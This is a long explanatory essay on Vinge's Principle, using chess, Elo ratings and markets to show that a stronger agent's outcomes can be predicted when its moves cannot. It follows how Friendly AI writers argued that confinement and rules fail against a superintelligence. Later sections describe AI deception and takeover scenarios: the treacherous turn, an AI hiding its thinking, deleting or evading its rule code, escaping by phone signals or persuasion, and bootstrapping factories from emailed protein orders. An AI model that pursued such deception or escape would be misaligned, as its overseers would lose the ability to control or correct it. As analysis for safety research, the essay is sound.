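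You know that Deep Blue plays a move because it is good, and that RandomBlue's choice has nothing to do with whether the move is good. A forecast that lists only the probability of each move leaves this out. In Arbital's terms, your beliefs about the consequences of Deep Blue's actions "are not fully contained" in your probabilities for the actions, whereas they are for RandomBlue and the pinball.

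This can happen only because you are not logically omniscient, meaning you can't work out everything that follows from what you know. The board contains all the information about which move is good. If you could work out the good move, you would give it a probability of 100%, RandomBlue would play it every time, and the two opponents would be the same. A reader of the 2008 post considered a related case, in which Kasparov supplies the odds for his own moves. He thought a random player built from those odds would be extremely strong, and would play perfectly if Kasparov did.

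Readers also found a slip in Yudkowsky's wording. He had written that his random player would sometimes open by moving the pawn in front of its king's knight forward two squares, a dreadful move that Kasparov "would never make". But if Yudkowsky were sure Kasparov would never make it, he would have given it a probability of zero, and the random player would never make it either. One reader concluded that the random player's bad moves must come from mistakes in the forecast, not from chance.

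The simplified game shows that this doesn't follow. Over many positions, Deep Blue plays each move on your list one time in 20, so your forecast contains no mistake for RandomBlue to copy. RandomBlue plays each kind of move as often as Deep Blue does, but in the wrong positions.

### Calibration

The argument assumes that your forecast can be fair to both opponents, which Yudkowsky and Arbital call being well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if things they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten, things they call 90% likely about nine times in ten, and so on.

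Arbital's forecast of 20 legal moves at 5% each is guaranteed to be calibrated. You assign 5% to each of twenty moves, your opponent makes exactly one of them, and one in twenty is 5%. This works for any opponent, even if you know nothing about chess except which moves are legal. Calibration is therefore a low standard. Yudkowsky distinguished it from discrimination, how well a forecast separates what happens from what doesn't. Suppose you answer ten yes-or-no questions with 90% confidence and get one wrong, while someone else answers them with 80% confidence and gets two wrong. You are both perfectly calibrated, but you have better discrimination.

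Some readers objected that calibration, defined this way, hardly means anything. One imagined a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. A forecaster who gives heads and tails 50% each is perfectly calibrated, because exactly half of the outcomes he labels "50%" happen. If he changes his forecast to 49.9% for heads and 50.1% for tails, his calibration becomes terrible, because the outcomes he labels "49.9%" happen 99% of the time. Yet the two forecasts are nearly identical and equally bad.

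Another reader suggested a smoother test based on surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability you gave to what actually happened. Any forecast implies an expected average surprisal. A forecaster who is more surprised than that is overconfident, and one who is less surprised is underconfident. The forecaster with 49.9% and 50.1% is now off by only about 0.003 bits, whichever way the coin lands. But some wrong forecasts also pass this test. If an experiment has three possible results that happen 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, a forecast of 45%, 45% and 10% passes on average.

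The objections to calibration as a measure of forecast quality are correct, but they don't affect the comparison between Deep Blue and RandomBlue. That comparison uses calibration only to show that you haven't made a mistake about either opponent's moves. The results would differ in the same way under any forecast, as long as a stronger player than you chooses one set of moves and the other set is random. A better forecast would make RandomBlue a stronger player, but its strength would still be limited by the knowledge you put into it.

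### What an unexpected move tells you

In Section 1, the same unlikely move was bad news when Deep Blue played it and good news when RandomBlue did. A numerical example shows why. Suppose your opponent has two options. The first is a quiet move that you are sure gives him a 60% chance of winning. The second gives up his queen. You think there is a 90% chance that this is a blunder, leaving him a 20% chance of winning, and a 10% chance that it is brilliant, leaving him a 90% chance.

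Deep Blue will know whether the queen sacrifice works and will play it only if it does. So you forecast a 90% chance of the quiet move and a 10% chance of the sacrifice. RandomBlue picks between the two moves at random with the same odds, without knowing whether the sacrifice works. To limit the comparison to this one move, assume that both opponents play equally well afterwards.

| Your estimate of the opponent's winning chances | Before the move | After the quiet move | After the queen sacrifice |
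|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 63% | 60% | 90% |
| RandomBlue | 57% | 60% | 27% |

When Deep Blue gives up its queen, you learn that the sacrifice is brilliant, because Deep Blue wouldn't have played it otherwise, but the same move from RandomBlue is as likely to be a blunder as you thought before it was played. The 27% is the average of the figures for a blunder and a brilliant move, weighted by how likely you thought each was.

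In both cases you had given the sacrifice a 10% chance, so the move's improbability can't be what makes it informative. In *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) argue more generally that an observation is surprising when it undermines the model a person was using and suggests a different cause, and that improbability alone is not enough. If you give each of 20 moves a 5% chance, every move is improbable but none is surprising. Deep Blue's queen sacrifice is surprising because it undermines your view of the position.

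Computer scientists can also measure how surprising a good move is by how much calculation it takes to find. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) describes training a program to compose chess puzzles by rewarding it for positions that strong chess programs solve and weak ones don't. The largest part of the measure was how deep Stockfish had to search before it first found the solution.

How strongly a surprising move suggests a good one depends on how rarely the opponent makes mistakes. If he plays the queen sacrifice one time in 20 when it is a blunder, seeing it still raises your estimate of his chances, to about 68%. At one time in 12, it leaves your estimate unchanged. At one time in five, it lowers your estimate to about 45%.

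### Markets that an ordinary trader cannot beat

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient relative to you in some domain if it never makes a real error there that you can systematically predict. You should always take such an opponent's surprising moves seriously. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong, and instrumentally efficient if its strategy always serves its own goals at least as well as the best strategy you can think of.

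The idea comes from financial markets. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he enjoys the Super Mario games and thinks the company will make a lot of money. The people who sell him the shares have also heard of Super Mario. If they hadn't, and the shares were far too cheap, the first hedge fund to notice would buy them until the price rose too high for further profit. Traders compete by milliseconds to do this, so the price almost certainly reflects the uncle's idea already.

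The price may still be wrong. It may rise or fall sharply next month, and everyone will then agree that it was too low or too high, but the uncle can't tell in advance which. Just as the club player can't predict Deep Blue's moves but can predict that he will lose, the uncle can't predict the market's mistakes but can predict that he won't reliably do better than the market.

Arbital extends the point to a superintelligence that estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. It will get the number wrong, because nobody can count them exactly. But you can't predict that it will guess 10% too low on the grounds that hydrogen atoms are light and easy to overlook. If you can think of that mistake, so can the superintelligence, and it can correct for it. This argument assumes that the superintelligence can consider every hypothesis you can. If you could imagine a true explanation that it couldn't,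 you might be able to predict its errors.

Arbital states several limits to the parallel. A market sets prices but doesn't choose strategies, and nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a market that would design a good nuclear power station. The market is therefore a model only of epistemic efficiency. It also has no goal of its own, so there is nothing for it to win. If the uncle buys at random, he should expect to do about as well as the market, less his costs, whereas a club player who moves at random against Deep Blue should expect to lose badly. Markets are also only approximately efficient. Yudkowsky and Soares mention friends who made good money by foreseeing how the COVID lockdowns would affect share prices.

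Chess is the better example for strategies. Arbital advises an ordinary person to treat a modern chess program as instrumentally efficient relative to themselves, since it won't make any mistake they can understand as one. The page didn't extend this to humanity as a whole, because even the best programs at the time sometimes made moves that strong human players, given hours to think, could correctly identify as errors. Large companies are even further from instrumental efficiency. A company's share price often jumps when it dismisses a chief executive whom investors had thought bad for years, which means outsiders had already seen the mistake.

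A critic in the comments on Arbital's page questioned whether arguments about superintelligence need a property as strong as efficiency. He had seen very few that depend on a machine being smarter than people in every way, and he thought efficiency was sufficient for many interesting effects but necessary for almost none. The reply was that enough cognitive power would plausibly produce efficiency, and that efficiency is a short answer to anyone who claims an AI will do something foolish that a person could easily improve on.

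The critic's point holds for outcome prediction, which needs much less than efficiency. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that an opponent who is only moderately better than you will usually win, though he will sometimes make blunders that you correctly recognize. You would be right to bet on him even though not all of his odd moves are brilliant.

### How good the forecast is in chess

Chess players measure this with Elo ratings. If your opponent's rating is D points higher than yours, your expected score is

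E = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0. With equal ratings, D is 0 and E is 1/2. If D is 400, the power of ten is 10, so E is 1/11, or about 9%. If D is 1,200, the power of ten is 1,000, and E is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

| Opponent's advantage in rating points | Your expected score | Games needed, on average, to score one point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 2.8 |
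| 200 | 24% | 4.2 |
| 400 | 9% | 11 |
| 800 | 1% | 101 |
| 1,200 | 0.1% | 1,001 |

Because a draw counts as half a win, the expected score is not the same as the chance of winning. The formula gives a player rated 400 points below his opponent an expected score of about 9%, whether he wins one game in eleven and loses the rest or draws two in eleven and never wins.

A gap in skill affects outcome prediction much more than move prediction. In Regan and Haworth's data, a gap of 1,100 rating points lowered agreement with Rybka by only about thirteen percentage points. Under the formula, the same gap lowers the weaker player's expected score from 50% to less than 0.2%. A small advantage on each move adds up over a whole game, and a single serious mistake can decide it.

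The formula is hard to test for very large gaps because games between such unequal players are rare. Each 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten, so the figure for 1,200 points assumes that the pattern continues for three steps. Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, reports that the statistician Jeff Sonas found 199 games between January 2022 and April 2023 in which players rated from 2600 to 2799 faced opponents rated below 2000. The stronger players scored 192 points, or 96.5%, and the weaker players scored seven.

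All these gaps were greater than 600 points. For a gap of exactly 600, the formula gives the weaker side about 3%, or six points from 199 games, and for a gap of 800 it gives about two points. Since many of the gaps must have been well above 600, the amateurs probably did somewhat better than the formula predicts, though seven points is too small a sample to show by how much.

FIDE, the International Chess Federation, doesn't use the formula itself. Its regulations convert a difference in ratings into a scoring probability with tables that, unlike the formula, treat a large enough gap as a certainty (FIDE, 2023). Until October 2025 this hardly mattered, because FIDE counted no gap as larger than 400 points, which gave the stronger player an expected score of at most 92%. It then removed the limit for players rated above 2650. As *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By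 Nakamura'* (2025) explains, their expected score is now 100% if the gap is more than 735 points, and they gain no rating points by winning. Sonas thought that a ceiling of 96% or 98% would probably be more realistic.

An error of this size makes little difference to the argument, though it would matter a great deal to someone who had to be right every time. If the weaker player's true expected score at a 1,200-point rating gap is 1% rather than 0.1%, the formula is wrong by a factor of ten, but a prediction that he will lose is still right at least 98% of the time.

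### What the forecast relies on

The prediction that Kasparov will beat a club player relies on four conditions.

1. **A known goal.** We know that Kasparov is trying to win.
2. **A known gap in skill.** We know that he is much the better player.
3. **Even starting resources.** Both players begin with the same pieces and the same time on the clock.
4. **A game settled by skill.** The better player's choices decide who wins.

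Yudkowsky stressed that the forecast depends on knowing the player's goal. He could predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knew what counts as success for him "within the confines of the chess board". If Kasparov were letting a child win, his moves would be just as hard to foresee, but a forecast based on his skill would be wrong about the winner. Similarly, if the friend taking you to the airport secretly wanted you to miss your flight and stay another week, his knowledge of the city would make you less likely to get there. If nobody knows a machine's goal, the forecast needs some other basis.

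The second condition is easy to overlook because the moves don't provide the knowledge it requires. Yudkowsky couldn't have told Kasparov from Mr. G by watching them play. He knew Kasparov was better from Kasparov's results, which is also where Elo ratings come from. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* argued that we know almost nothing about how Kasparov wins, but can predict from his track record that he will win again.

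Without an adequate record of past results, the outcome can be as hard to predict as the moves. A comment on Arbital's *Deep Blue* points out that Kasparov won the first match against the machine in 1996, by 4–2. Under the Elo formula, that score put him about 120 points ahead and made him the favourite for the rematch. He lost it in 1997 by 3.5–2.5, as Regan records in his history of computer chess. IBM had improved the machine between the matches, so the 1996 result was a poor guide to the rematch. A six-game match is also weak evidence of which of two nearly equal players is stronger.

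Ratings also apply only within the group of players whose results produced them. An observer can't simply put a program's rating from games against other programs into the formula with a human rating, because the two scales may have different zero points. Comparing them requires games between people and programs, and once there are enough of those, the observer is no longer predicting the result of a new kind of contest.

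The third and fourth conditions are easy to overlook in chess because every ordinary rated game starts from the same position and involves no dice. Contests in general don't guarantee either. The thermostat has a known goal and a working switch, but it still fails on a cold enough night if the heater is too small.

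## How did early Friendly AI writers use the idea against plans to outwit a machine?

Writers on Friendly AI put the four-step argument together gradually. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) rejected schemes for controlling an AI, but his reasons didn't include unpredictability, which he raised separately. In 2012, two of his colleagues gave the clearest statement of the argument that control fails because people can't foresee how a machine will get around it. These writers also concluded from the same premise that designers should work on choosing the machine's goals.

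### Designing for the worst case

The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001. In section 2, Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. He wrote that such solutions might work very well for a time but would "fail utterly in the long term". He expected AIs to quickly improve themselves far beyond the human level. A machine that behaves well only because it wrongly believes someone is watching will stop when it learns the truth.

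This rule covers every plan to outwit an AI, because such a plan works only if the AI doesn't find a strategy that the planners missed. It also covers plans that require no foresight, such as keeping the machine too slow to do harm. The rule is needed because the machine will grow more capable. People can know that a restraint that holds it now won't hold it later, even if they can't predict how it will escape.

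Section 2.2 sets out the assumptions that a designer should make. Yudkowsky called them "conservative" in an engineer's sense, which can be the opposite of a forecaster's. If you are forecasting the income from a toll bridge, the conservative assumption is that half as many people as expected will drive over it. If you are building the bridge, the conservative assumption is that ten times as many will, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Among the assumptions he listed were these:

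| Subject | Assumption a designer should not rely on | Assumption to design for |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of self-improvement | The AI takes months or years to surpass humans | It becomes superintelligent in weeks or hours |
| Balance of power | The AI has to cooperate with people to survive | It has its own advanced nanotechnology, and power is very unequal |
| Mistakes | Someone can always pull the plug on the first version | The designers can't afford a single error that they can't undo |
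| Visibility | People can observe its thinking and know that it is Friendly | It would probably succeed in hiding unfriendly thoughts if it tried |
| The programmers | They have completely understood the problem | They make fundamental philosophical errors |

A designer can plan for all of these conditions without thinking any of them probable. Yudkowsky did believe that a very fast rise to superintelligence was the most likely course, but he gave a separate reason for planning for it. A machine that stays Friendly when it has nanotechnology will probably stay Friendly when it runs a city's traffic lights, but the reverse may not be true.

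He also wanted a wide margin of safety, because "the future always has one surprise you didn't anticipate". This remark comes close to an argument from unpredictability, but it is about events in general.

### The adversarial attitude

Section 4 is mostly about the mistake of expecting an AI to have human feelings. Yudkowsky thought that people resent being ordered about, seek power and rebel against chiefs because evolution gave them instincts for living in tribes, and that such complicated instincts would not appear in a computer program by themselves. Films had therefore trained people to worry about the wrong things, such as revolt by AIs they thought of as slaves or betrayal by AIs they thought of as allies.

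He called this the adversarial attitude. It leads designers to pile up safeguards against dangers that would arise only long after the AI had begun to go wrong. "That's not where the battle is won," he wrote. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

The passage argues that designers who concentrate on safeguards neglect the machine's goals, where the trouble would start, though its last sentence, taken alone, sounds like a prediction that a hostile machine would defeat any safeguard. The reasons for expecting designers to lose are in the table in section 2.2. The AI could probably hide its thinking, and power would be very unequal.

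None of these grounds depends on Vinge's Principle. A chess player with only a king against a king and queen may see each move coming and still lose, because the other side has too much force. A machine can hide its thinking from its owner even if it is no cleverer than the owner.

Yudkowsky came closest to discussing a plan to outwit a machine when he wrote about wish stories. In the stories he called diabolic, a genie or devil resents its orders and deliberately twists the words. In those he called golemic, after the clay servant of Jewish legend, the servant fails to understand its orders and, for example, polishes the dishes until they are as thin as paper. He complained that people debated AI in the same way, with one person adding endless clauses to a wish to cover special cases and another asking what would happen if the AI took a clause to mean something else.

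Someone who adds clauses in this way is trying to list every misreading in advance. Yudkowsky replied that a well-made mind needs no such list, rather than that a cleverer reader will always find one more misreading. When you decide to cross the street, you don't worry that you will take "crossing" to mean paving it over, or spend the rest of your life going back and forth. You can trust a wish that your own mind produced. He therefore wanted designers to aim for what he called unity of will, in which the AI would arrive at the same wishes as an idealised, altruistic human, for the same reasons.

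Yudkowsky still wanted designers to build safeguards. Radiation might flip a bit in the machine's memory, or a programmer might make a mistake, and either could produce an AI that the present one would regard as unfriendly. A Friendly AI should therefore agree that safeguards are necessary and help to build them. Yudkowsky distinguished the "professional paranoid", who guards against malfunction, from the "adversarial paranoid", who guards against treachery. He joked that anyone who began to think in terms of controlling the AI should lose their licence as a Friendship programmer.

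Yudkowsky applied the same criticism to politics. Almost every proposal he had heard for regulating AI would require some feature because it was supposedly unbreakable or impossible to remove. These proposals were usually modeled on Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Yudkowsky thought such rules appealed to people because they sounded absolute, and he expected any law of this kind to be unworkable.

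Yudkowsky discussed unpredictability at the end of section 6.3, in the closing pages of the main text, where he wrote of "a core of unknowability at the center of the Singularity". He thought people might face philosophical crises that they could not anticipate, just as a dog could not have anticipated the NASDAQ stock exchange. Since an AI's makers could not work out the answers beforehand, he concluded that they should build a mind able to deal with such crises at least as well and as altruistically as a human would, rather than try to build a "predictable tool".

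So he used the idea here as a reason to give a Friendly AI good judgement, not as an argument about containing a hostile one. A reader can combine it with the sentence about having already lost to get something like the four-step argument. That combination is a later reconstruction, though a natural one, since the ban on relying on limited intelligence already supports a similar conclusion.

### From control to design, 2002 to 2008

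In 2002 Yudkowsky also played a confined AI in two typed conversations, and both times the person acting as gatekeeper agreed to let him out.

Late in the same year, Yudkowsky (2008) described in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* how he had looked back at the AI designs he proposed in 1997 and realised that they would have been disastrous if anyone had built them. He had constructed careful arguments for pressing ahead without full knowledge. He concluded that he should have refused to proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe", as one would with ground that might contain a landmine. Other would-be builders of AI told him, in effect, "I do not know it cannot work," and he thought they were treating their ignorance as a point in their favour.

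This puts the burden of proof on the builder. The argument doesn't mention smarter agents, but it matters for plans to outwit a machine, because people who propose them often challenge critics to name the escape route. By Yudkowsky's standard, the critics' failure to name one would not show that the plan is safe.

Yudkowsky's best-known early treatment of the subject was a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. In a draft dated 31 August 2006, he wrote that nobody can predict what an arbitrary AI will do (Yudkowsky, 2006). Henry Rice's 1953 theorem implies that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program does even something as simple as multiplication. Yet engineers make chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they understand.

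He compared this with building a bridge. Civil engineers can't tell, for every possible heap of steel, whether it would carry a 30-ton vehicle. They need to find only one design that they know would, and they can leave a margin because they don't have to calculate the exact weight at which it would fall. He worried that researchers would accumulate algorithms that worked without understanding how the whole system worked, and would believe without good reason that it was friendly. He thought they would then resemble the alchemists, who could not explain why their reagents should turn lead into gold rather than gold into lead.

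The unpredictability in this argument is the undecidability described in Section 1, which applies to stupid programs as well as clever ones. The argument's advice to design what you can understand, and not to try to foresee the behaviour of what you can't, fits well with Vingean unpredictability but rests on a different theorem.

Yudkowsky came closer to Vinge's idea in the next part of the draft, where he discussed how people underestimate intelligence. They picture a clever person as helpless against an armed one, "as if guns had grown on trees". Early humans had no remarkable claws, teeth or armour, and nothing about them would have suggested to other animals that they would one day drive tanks. A lion that listed every way an ape could hurt it would have left out the weapons that mattered, because they didn't exist yet. In 2015 Yudkowsky called an agent with this kind of advantage strongly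 uncontainable, and used the air conditioner as an example.

The chapter appeared in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in a volume edited by Milan Ćirković and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who had criticised Vinge ten years earlier.

### Rules and loopholes

The premise and the conclusion appear together in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a chapter by Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) of MIRI. They asked what would happen if somebody programmed a moral theory into a superintelligence. They called such a machine a "superoptimizer", meaning it would be very good at achieving its goals, whatever those were. They avoided "intelligence" because people tend to associate it with other good qualities, such as honesty.

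They first considered rules that designers add to a machine outside its goals, forbidding some ways of achieving them. They concluded that such rules were unlikely to restrain the machine much, and their reasoning closely follows the four steps in Section 1. The machine would get round the intention of the rules "in ways we cannot imagine" (step 1). It would recognise the rules as obstacles to its goals and use all its power to remove or evade them (step 2). The rules could succeed only if people could "out-think" the machine (step 3). Such rules are therefore no solution (step 4).

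Muehlhauser and Helm also noted that the machine could delete the part of its code that contains the rules, or build new machines without them. Since people can imagine both methods, designers can try to prevent them, for instance by storing the rules where the machine can't write to them. The argument therefore has to rest on methods that nobody has named, so it depends on the claim about imagination.

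Early Friendly AI writers compared the machine to a lawyer who exploits loopholes in a legal code, though they expected far worse effects. Lawyers can find loopholes even in laws written by people as clever as themselves, because the drafter has to think of every case and the lawyer needs to find only one the drafter missed. A smarter opponent makes this imbalance worse.

Most of the chapter's other objections would hold even if people could predict the machine's every move. If designers put a rule such as "do not harm humans" inside the machine's goals, the machine will try to obey it, but the designers then have to define "harm" and "human" exactly. Rules may also conflict, or every available action may cause some harm.

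Muehlhauser and Helm also doubted that a machine could safely learn ethics from examples. Again citing unpredictability, they argued that a superintelligence would create situations so new that no set of past cases could prepare it for them. They repeated a story in which the army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden in a forest, but it learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead. Yudkowsky (2012) wrote in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that the story may be apocryphal, since he could find no first-hand report of it.

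### Bostrom and the Arbital rules

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments to a much larger audience and sorted the possible safeguards into two groups. Capability control limits what a machine can do by confining it, giving it incentives to cooperate, keeping it weak, or installing tripwires that shut it down when they detect something suspicious. Motivation selection shapes the machine's goals. Bostrom regarded capability control as at best a temporary and auxiliary measure. Unless people meant to keep a superintelligence confined forever, they would eventually have to get its goals right.

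Bostrom thought confinement could be useful, particularly during a machine's development, but his best-known warning about relying on it was what he called the treacherous turn. An AI with bad goals has reason to behave well while it is weak and to stop when it is strong enough to win, so good behaviour in confinement is poor evidence of good motives. The warning builds on Yudkowsky's 2001 argument that an AI could probably hide its thinking. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) had also suggested that unsafe AIs might imitate benevolence until they became powerful.

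Bostrom used something closer to Vinge's Principle when he described how an AI might take power. He specified that the AI would not choose a plan so stupid that people today could see why it must fail, and he noted that this rules out many science-fiction stories in which humans win. This is the idea of instrumental efficiency from Section 3.

In the Arbital pages of about 2015 to 2017, Yudkowsky turned the argument into rules for designers. On the page defining cognitive uncontainability, he called uncontainability in the real world one of the most critical properties an advanced agent can have. Unlike a chess program, a machine with this property can act on the world by means nobody has thought of.

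The page on the "nearest unblocked strategy" explains why this defeats attempts to fix one bad behaviour at a time. Suppose a machine scores every possible action and takes the one with the highest score. That action turns out to be harmful, so the designers attach a large penalty to it. The machine then takes the next best action, which is likely to be similar, since whatever made the first action score well usually makes similar actions score well too. Yudkowsky's example was a machine meant to make people happy, which starts giving them heroin and, when its programmers penalise that, switches to another drug.

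Suppose a thousand harmful actions score higher than the best harmless one, and the designers foresee and block 999 of them. A machine that searches well enough to find the remaining action will take it, so foreseeing 99.9% of the dangers has made no difference to whether it does harm. A random process would be much safer with the same actions blocked, because it would hardly ever hit on the one harmful action left. This is the same difference as between Deep Blue and RandomBlue.

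In the "omnipotence test", a designer imagines that the AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome. If the AI would then do something destructive, the designer should treat this as a fault in the design now, even if the real machine is far too weak to do it. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would use computing power to run a program that would harm them if it could. The test turns the 2001 ban on relying on an AI's limited intelligence into a question. The designer only has to examine the AI's goals, not predict its moves, because an omnipotent agent needs no strategy.

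The "non-adversarial principle" is the successor to the warning against the adversarial attitude. Under it, designers should ensure that the AI and its operators never come into conflict. If a machine has an off switch, they should first ask how to build a machine that wants the switch to be there, and only then how to guard it. If they don't want the machine to use the internet, they should try to build one that wouldn't use it even if connected, though they may still keep it disconnected as a fallback. Yudkowsky compared such measures to the containment building around a nuclear reactor, which engineers provide even though they don't plan for the core to melt.

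Only the warning about the nearest unblocked strategy depends on designers having overlooked something. The other two rules would be sensible even for designers who could foresee everything, because conflict with a powerful machine is worth avoiding.

### Choosing what the machine aims at

The alternative to outwitting a machine starts from what people can know about it even when they can't foresee its moves. Yudkowsky and colleagues explained this in 2010 with the example of Deep Blue. Inspecting the program isn't enough to establish that it will beat Kasparov, but it might show that the program searches for winning positions and not losing ones. The researchers hoped that people might similarly be able to guarantee what an AI is trying to do, though not the result.

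This is consistent with Section 3, where the result was the predictable part, because a result can be predicted without being proved. A club player can be almost sure of losing to Kasparov, but a proof would have to cover every game that could follow, including the opponent's choices. The program's aim, by contrast, is in the code its builders wrote. Arthur Samuel drew much the same distinction in 1960, when he credited the programmer with any intentions his checkers program seemed to have.

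Yudkowsky and colleagues thought a guarantee mattered most for an AI that rewrites itself. The AI can learn from a tactic that fails in the outside world and try another, but if it changes its own code a million times, none of the changes can be allowed to be catastrophic. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI's goals, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

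Early Friendly AI writers expected an AI's own goals to help keep it friendly. In their example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. An AI that can correctly predict the effects of changes to itself should likewise refuse any that would spoil its goals. The task was therefore to find, among all possible minds, one that "prefers to be Friendly". They contrasted this with adding a conscience module to restrain a machine that wanted something else. Such a module would be the kind of rule outside the machine's goals that Muehlhauser and Helm expected a superintelligence to evade, whereas a machine has no reason to evade its own goals.

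Unpredictability then becomes much less threatening. A passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport doesn't need to predict the turns, because they all help get him there. Designers who have chosen the right goal benefit when the machine finds a move they could not have found, but if the goal is wrong, the same ability works against them, and they have no list of the ways it might do so.

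Muehlhauser and Helm gave examples of what a wrong goal might lead to. A machine told to maximise pleasure might fill the universe with tiny digital minds, each repeating the same pleasant experience. A machine told to minimise human suffering might painlessly kill everybody. One told to satisfy people's desires might rewire their brains so that they wanted only to lie on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm claimed only that such a machine would probably use methods its designers had not expected or wanted, not that they knew what it would do. Designers who choose a machine's goal therefore don't have to foresee its strategies, but they do have to specify what they want well enough that any strategy that achieves it is acceptable.

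People are poor judges of what they want, which makes this hard. Muehlhauser and Helm described an experiment in which researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had not chosen. Very few men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred it. One said he liked the woman's smile, although he had picked a solemn face.

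The writers therefore didn't propose a fixed list of human values. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought it more important that an AI want to learn Friendliness, and be able to, than that its makers get every instruction right at the start, since they would almost certainly make errors. Yudkowsky and colleagues added that an AI with the explicit moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that the first self-improving AI act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished to be. He called this coherent extrapolated volition.

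Muehlhauser and Helm recommended theories of this kind as promising, and listed the questions these theories left open. Nobody knew whose values to extrapolate, how far different people's values would converge, whether a computer could carry out the calculation, or how much harm a small error in it would do.

Critics doubted that the proposal told anyone what to do. Yudkowsky's 2012 chapter opens with the same warning as his chapter on global risk. In a reply published in the same volume, Colin Allen, a philosopher who had written on the ethics of machines, summed up the chapter's advice as choosing a powerful enough process with an appropriate target. He compared this to a stockbroker's "buy low, sell high", which is hard to fault but gives no practical guidance. Allen added that real engineers don't start with only a target. They adapt, test and refine existing designs, and the risks might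 be quite different if superhuman AI grew out of self-driving cars than if it grew out of military robots.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, had made a related objection in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also thought this approach would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so somebody less careful would build one first. Another reader answered that being first was useless unless the plan led to a good outcome.

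Allen and Legg criticize the remedy, but they don't show that out-thinking a hostile machine would work any better. Their criticisms do reveal a weakness in the Deep Blue example. Its builders could choose its aim because chess has an exact definition of winning and they wrote the program themselves. Human values have no such definition, and nobody writes the contents of a modern neural network by hand.

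## Does it follow that every plan to outwit a superintelligence fails?

Vinge's Principle alone does not imply that every such plan fails. The builders of the prison in Section 1 listed every escape route they could think of and closed each one. Someone who accepts the principle might conclude that nobody can show the prison will hold, that it will probably fail, or that it has already failed. These conclusions are easy to confuse because all three count against building the prison, but each needs more support than the one before.

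### From "unproven" to "doomed"

The claim that nobody can show the prison will hold requires only that the builders can't rule out an escape route they have missed. According to Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, even designers who had closed every route would find it hard to be confident that they had. The page gives two examples of routes that are hard to rule out: an AI could send mobile-phone signals by varying how it uses its own memory, or it could persuade its operators to release it. It does add that neither would now be unexpected, because people have already thought of any route a writer can describe.

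This conclusion is about the builders' evidence, so it doesn't follow that every plan fails. Similarly, a householder who has lost the certificate for his wiring can't show that the wiring is safe, but most such houses never catch fire.

To conclude that the prison will probably fail, one needs four premises.

1. There is a way out that isn't on the builders' list.
2. The AI would find it.
3. The AI wants to get out.
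4. The AI has the means to use the way out.

All four premises must be true for the argument to work. If each has a 90% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that the AI escapes by an unlisted route is 66%. At 80% each, it is 41%. So someone who finds every premise likely can still reasonably expect the prison to hold.

Vinge's Principle supports only the first two premises, and those only partly. Builders who can't foresee the AI's moves have reason to suspect that their list is incomplete, but the AI can escape only if a way out exists. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons for expecting disaster from artificial general intelligence, allows that a superintelligence might be unable to defeat a person at noughts and crosses. He thinks human minds are much less safe, because people understand them poorly and a machine could exploit their susceptibility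 to illusions, hypnosis and mania. He therefore expects confinement to work only on relatively weak machines.

The second premise fails if the AI has blind spots. In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) hypothesized that even a superintelligence might have stable delusions, which would lead it to make obviously irrational decisions when an opponent exploits them. If so, an AI that is better than people overall could still miss a particular route. But to rely on this, builders would have to know where the blind spot was and that the AI would never correct it. Yudkowsky told designers in 2001 not to rely on an AI believing something false.

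The third premise is about the AI's goals, and the fourth is about its resources. Neither follows from the builders' inability to predict its moves. Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently capable AI needs hardly any resources at the start, because it can get them through almost any channel to the outside. In his example, it orders custom proteins by email and persuades somebody to mix them, which produces a first tiny factory that it can use to build more machines. The fourth premise then depends on the first two, because the AI has to find such a method before it can use it.

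Yudkowsky argues for more than the weakest conclusion. He claims that the methods people actually have will almost certainly fail, and that claim needs all four premises. He doesn't demand proof of safety, since he wrote that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also doesn't think safety is impossible in principle. He thought that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months.

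### A toy calculation

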